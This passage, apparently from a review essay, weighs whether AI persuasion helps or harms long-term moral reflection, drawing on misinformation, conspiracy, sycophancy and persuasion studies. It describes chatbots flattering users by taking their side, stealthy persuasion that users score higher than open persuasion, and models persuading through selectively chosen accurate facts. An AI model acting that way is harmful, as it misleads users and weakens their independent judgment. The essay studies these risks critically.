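Correcting people's mistakes doesn't necessarily teach them to avoid new ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each session, held at the start of the study and two and four weeks later, they judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

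Talking with the AI raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. They got worse at spotting fake news, but judged real news about as accurately as before.

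The data from Rani and colleagues suggest a milder effect than their conclusion that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation over time. Accuracy before using the AI in each session had fallen by only 6.8 points by week four, and that drop could be due to chance (−15.3 to +1.7). Most of the decline therefore appeared right after people used the AI, when they may have been tired or less willing to make an effort. Everyone in the study used the AI, so we can't tell how people would have done after a month of judging headlines without it. Still, there is little sign that people learned to judge headlines better on their own.

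The AI's task was also unusually easy, because the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong from their original 55. They therefore did not test what happens when the AI is confidently mistaken. People who accept its corrections four times out of five might well accept many of its errors too.

The researchers also found that the AI had asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at detecting fakes. They suggest that questions may teach better than answers. But these people had judged the headlines before talking to the AI in that session, so their better judgment may have prompted the questions rather than resulted from them. An experiment that randomly assigned people to receive questions or answers would settle this, and would show whether a long reflection needs AI that argues or asks questions.

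### The case for optimism

The conspiracy experiments found that people do change their minds when they hear evidence. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate also weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its case against them. On a hopeful reading, if developers can keep AI accurate, people will hear better arguments for true claims than for false ones.

By helping people get the facts right, AI could settle many moral disputes, because people who seem to disagree about values often disagree about facts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. AI could also point out reasoning errors that people would immediately recognize, and it could help far more people take part in decisions. Tessler and colleagues describe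 how American patients and doctors revised the rules for allocating donated kidneys through public consultation. Both groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

Most effects fade quickly, which is also reassuring. A bad argument that people hear once won't permanently set a society's values, and someone who hears the other side can return to their earlier view. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the effect of the first.

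*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should let AI make most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. These AIs would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is much better than locking in people's current values. On this view, it matters less whether ordinary people can judge an AI's arguments about every question. But they would still have to judge the case for handing over the decisions, and AI systems might help make that case.

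### The case for concern

A model's accuracy offers the least protection against being misled on moral questions, where a long reflection would need it most. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a truthful model can say little in their favor. But a model could argue for either side of a moral question, such as how to weigh the interests of future people against those of the living, without stating anything false. GPT-4o could persuade people to believe even conspiracy theories by selecting mostly accurate facts.

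Leaving the final judgment to people offers less protection than it seems to, because they can have complete control over a decision and still base it on arguments an AI chose for them. If most people use the same model, its leaning would become part of how the whole society thinks, and few people would be left who had reached their views some other way and could notice the change. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect that contests now decided by human motivation and reasoning could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI.

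Commercial pressure wouldn't necessarily make AI better at helping people reflect either. Velez and colleagues used a scoring model trained on user preferences to compare replies to the same messages, and openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower than stealthy ones. That suggests users would dislike a chatbot that lectures them. But in the experiments on sycophancy, people preferred and trusted the chatbot that took their side, so a chatbot designed to be popular would mostly tell people they are already right.

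Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, and to ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is mistaken. They also doubt that better reasoning would bring everyone to the same values. People's values may move further apart as they reflect, just as two people who set out from one spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. The most worrying possibility they raise is an idea that people are likely to adopt once they consider it, and that then discourages further change. No experiment has found anything like that, and the effects measured so far are moderate and most fade.

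AI that sticks to the truth should help people most where their disagreement rests on facts, and the evidence for this is good. Where they disagree about what matters, researchers have yet to show that better moral arguments persuade people more than worse ones do. The hope that good arguments will win over time depends on their having at least a small advantage, which could add up over many generations while errors in both directions canceled out. Without that advantage, more time and more persuasive AI would change people's minds more often but wouldn't favor the better arguments.

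### From a ten-minute chat to generations of debate

The longest follow-up reviewed here came about ten months after the conversation, and a moral reflection lasting 10,000 years would be some 12,000 times as long. Existing data can't show whether what remains of a persuasive effect by then is permanent or keeps fading. The difference hardly matters over a year or two, but it does over a lifetime. Over several lifetimes the question changes, because people who grew up with AI advisers would have no opinion from before that advice to return to.

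None of the studies reviewed here let people consult rival AI advisers and decide between them. The closest is the correction that followed the conspiracy conversations, but participants did not choose to hear it, and it always came last. In a long debate, repeated rebuttals could expose false claims, as they do in a courtroom, or leave people confused and inclined to trust whichever AI they liked better. A useful experiment would have two models argue opposite sides of a question with a known answer, and test whether people end up closer to the truth than they do after hearing only one side.

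No one has followed people who freely chose an AI adviser and kept it for years. The eight-week experiment came closest, but the researchers supplied the chatbot and paid people to use it. Participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the persuasion began. The persuasive effect was larger among people who trusted it (0.060 SD versus 0.021), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If trust does make people easier to persuade, a chatbot that has given someone good advice on taxes and health for years could influence their moral views more than an unfamiliar chatbot does in a paid survey.

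There is even less evidence on basic values. The experiments mostly measured judgments about single cases, opinions about policies, or warmth toward a group. A person can change many of these views and keep the same values, for instance after learning that a policy doesn't work. Someone could also come to care about different things and still give the same answers on every policy in the survey. To study moral reflection, researchers would have to ask people what they care about and why, see how they apply those values to cases nobody has discussed with them, and check years later whether they still endorse the reasons that changed their minds.
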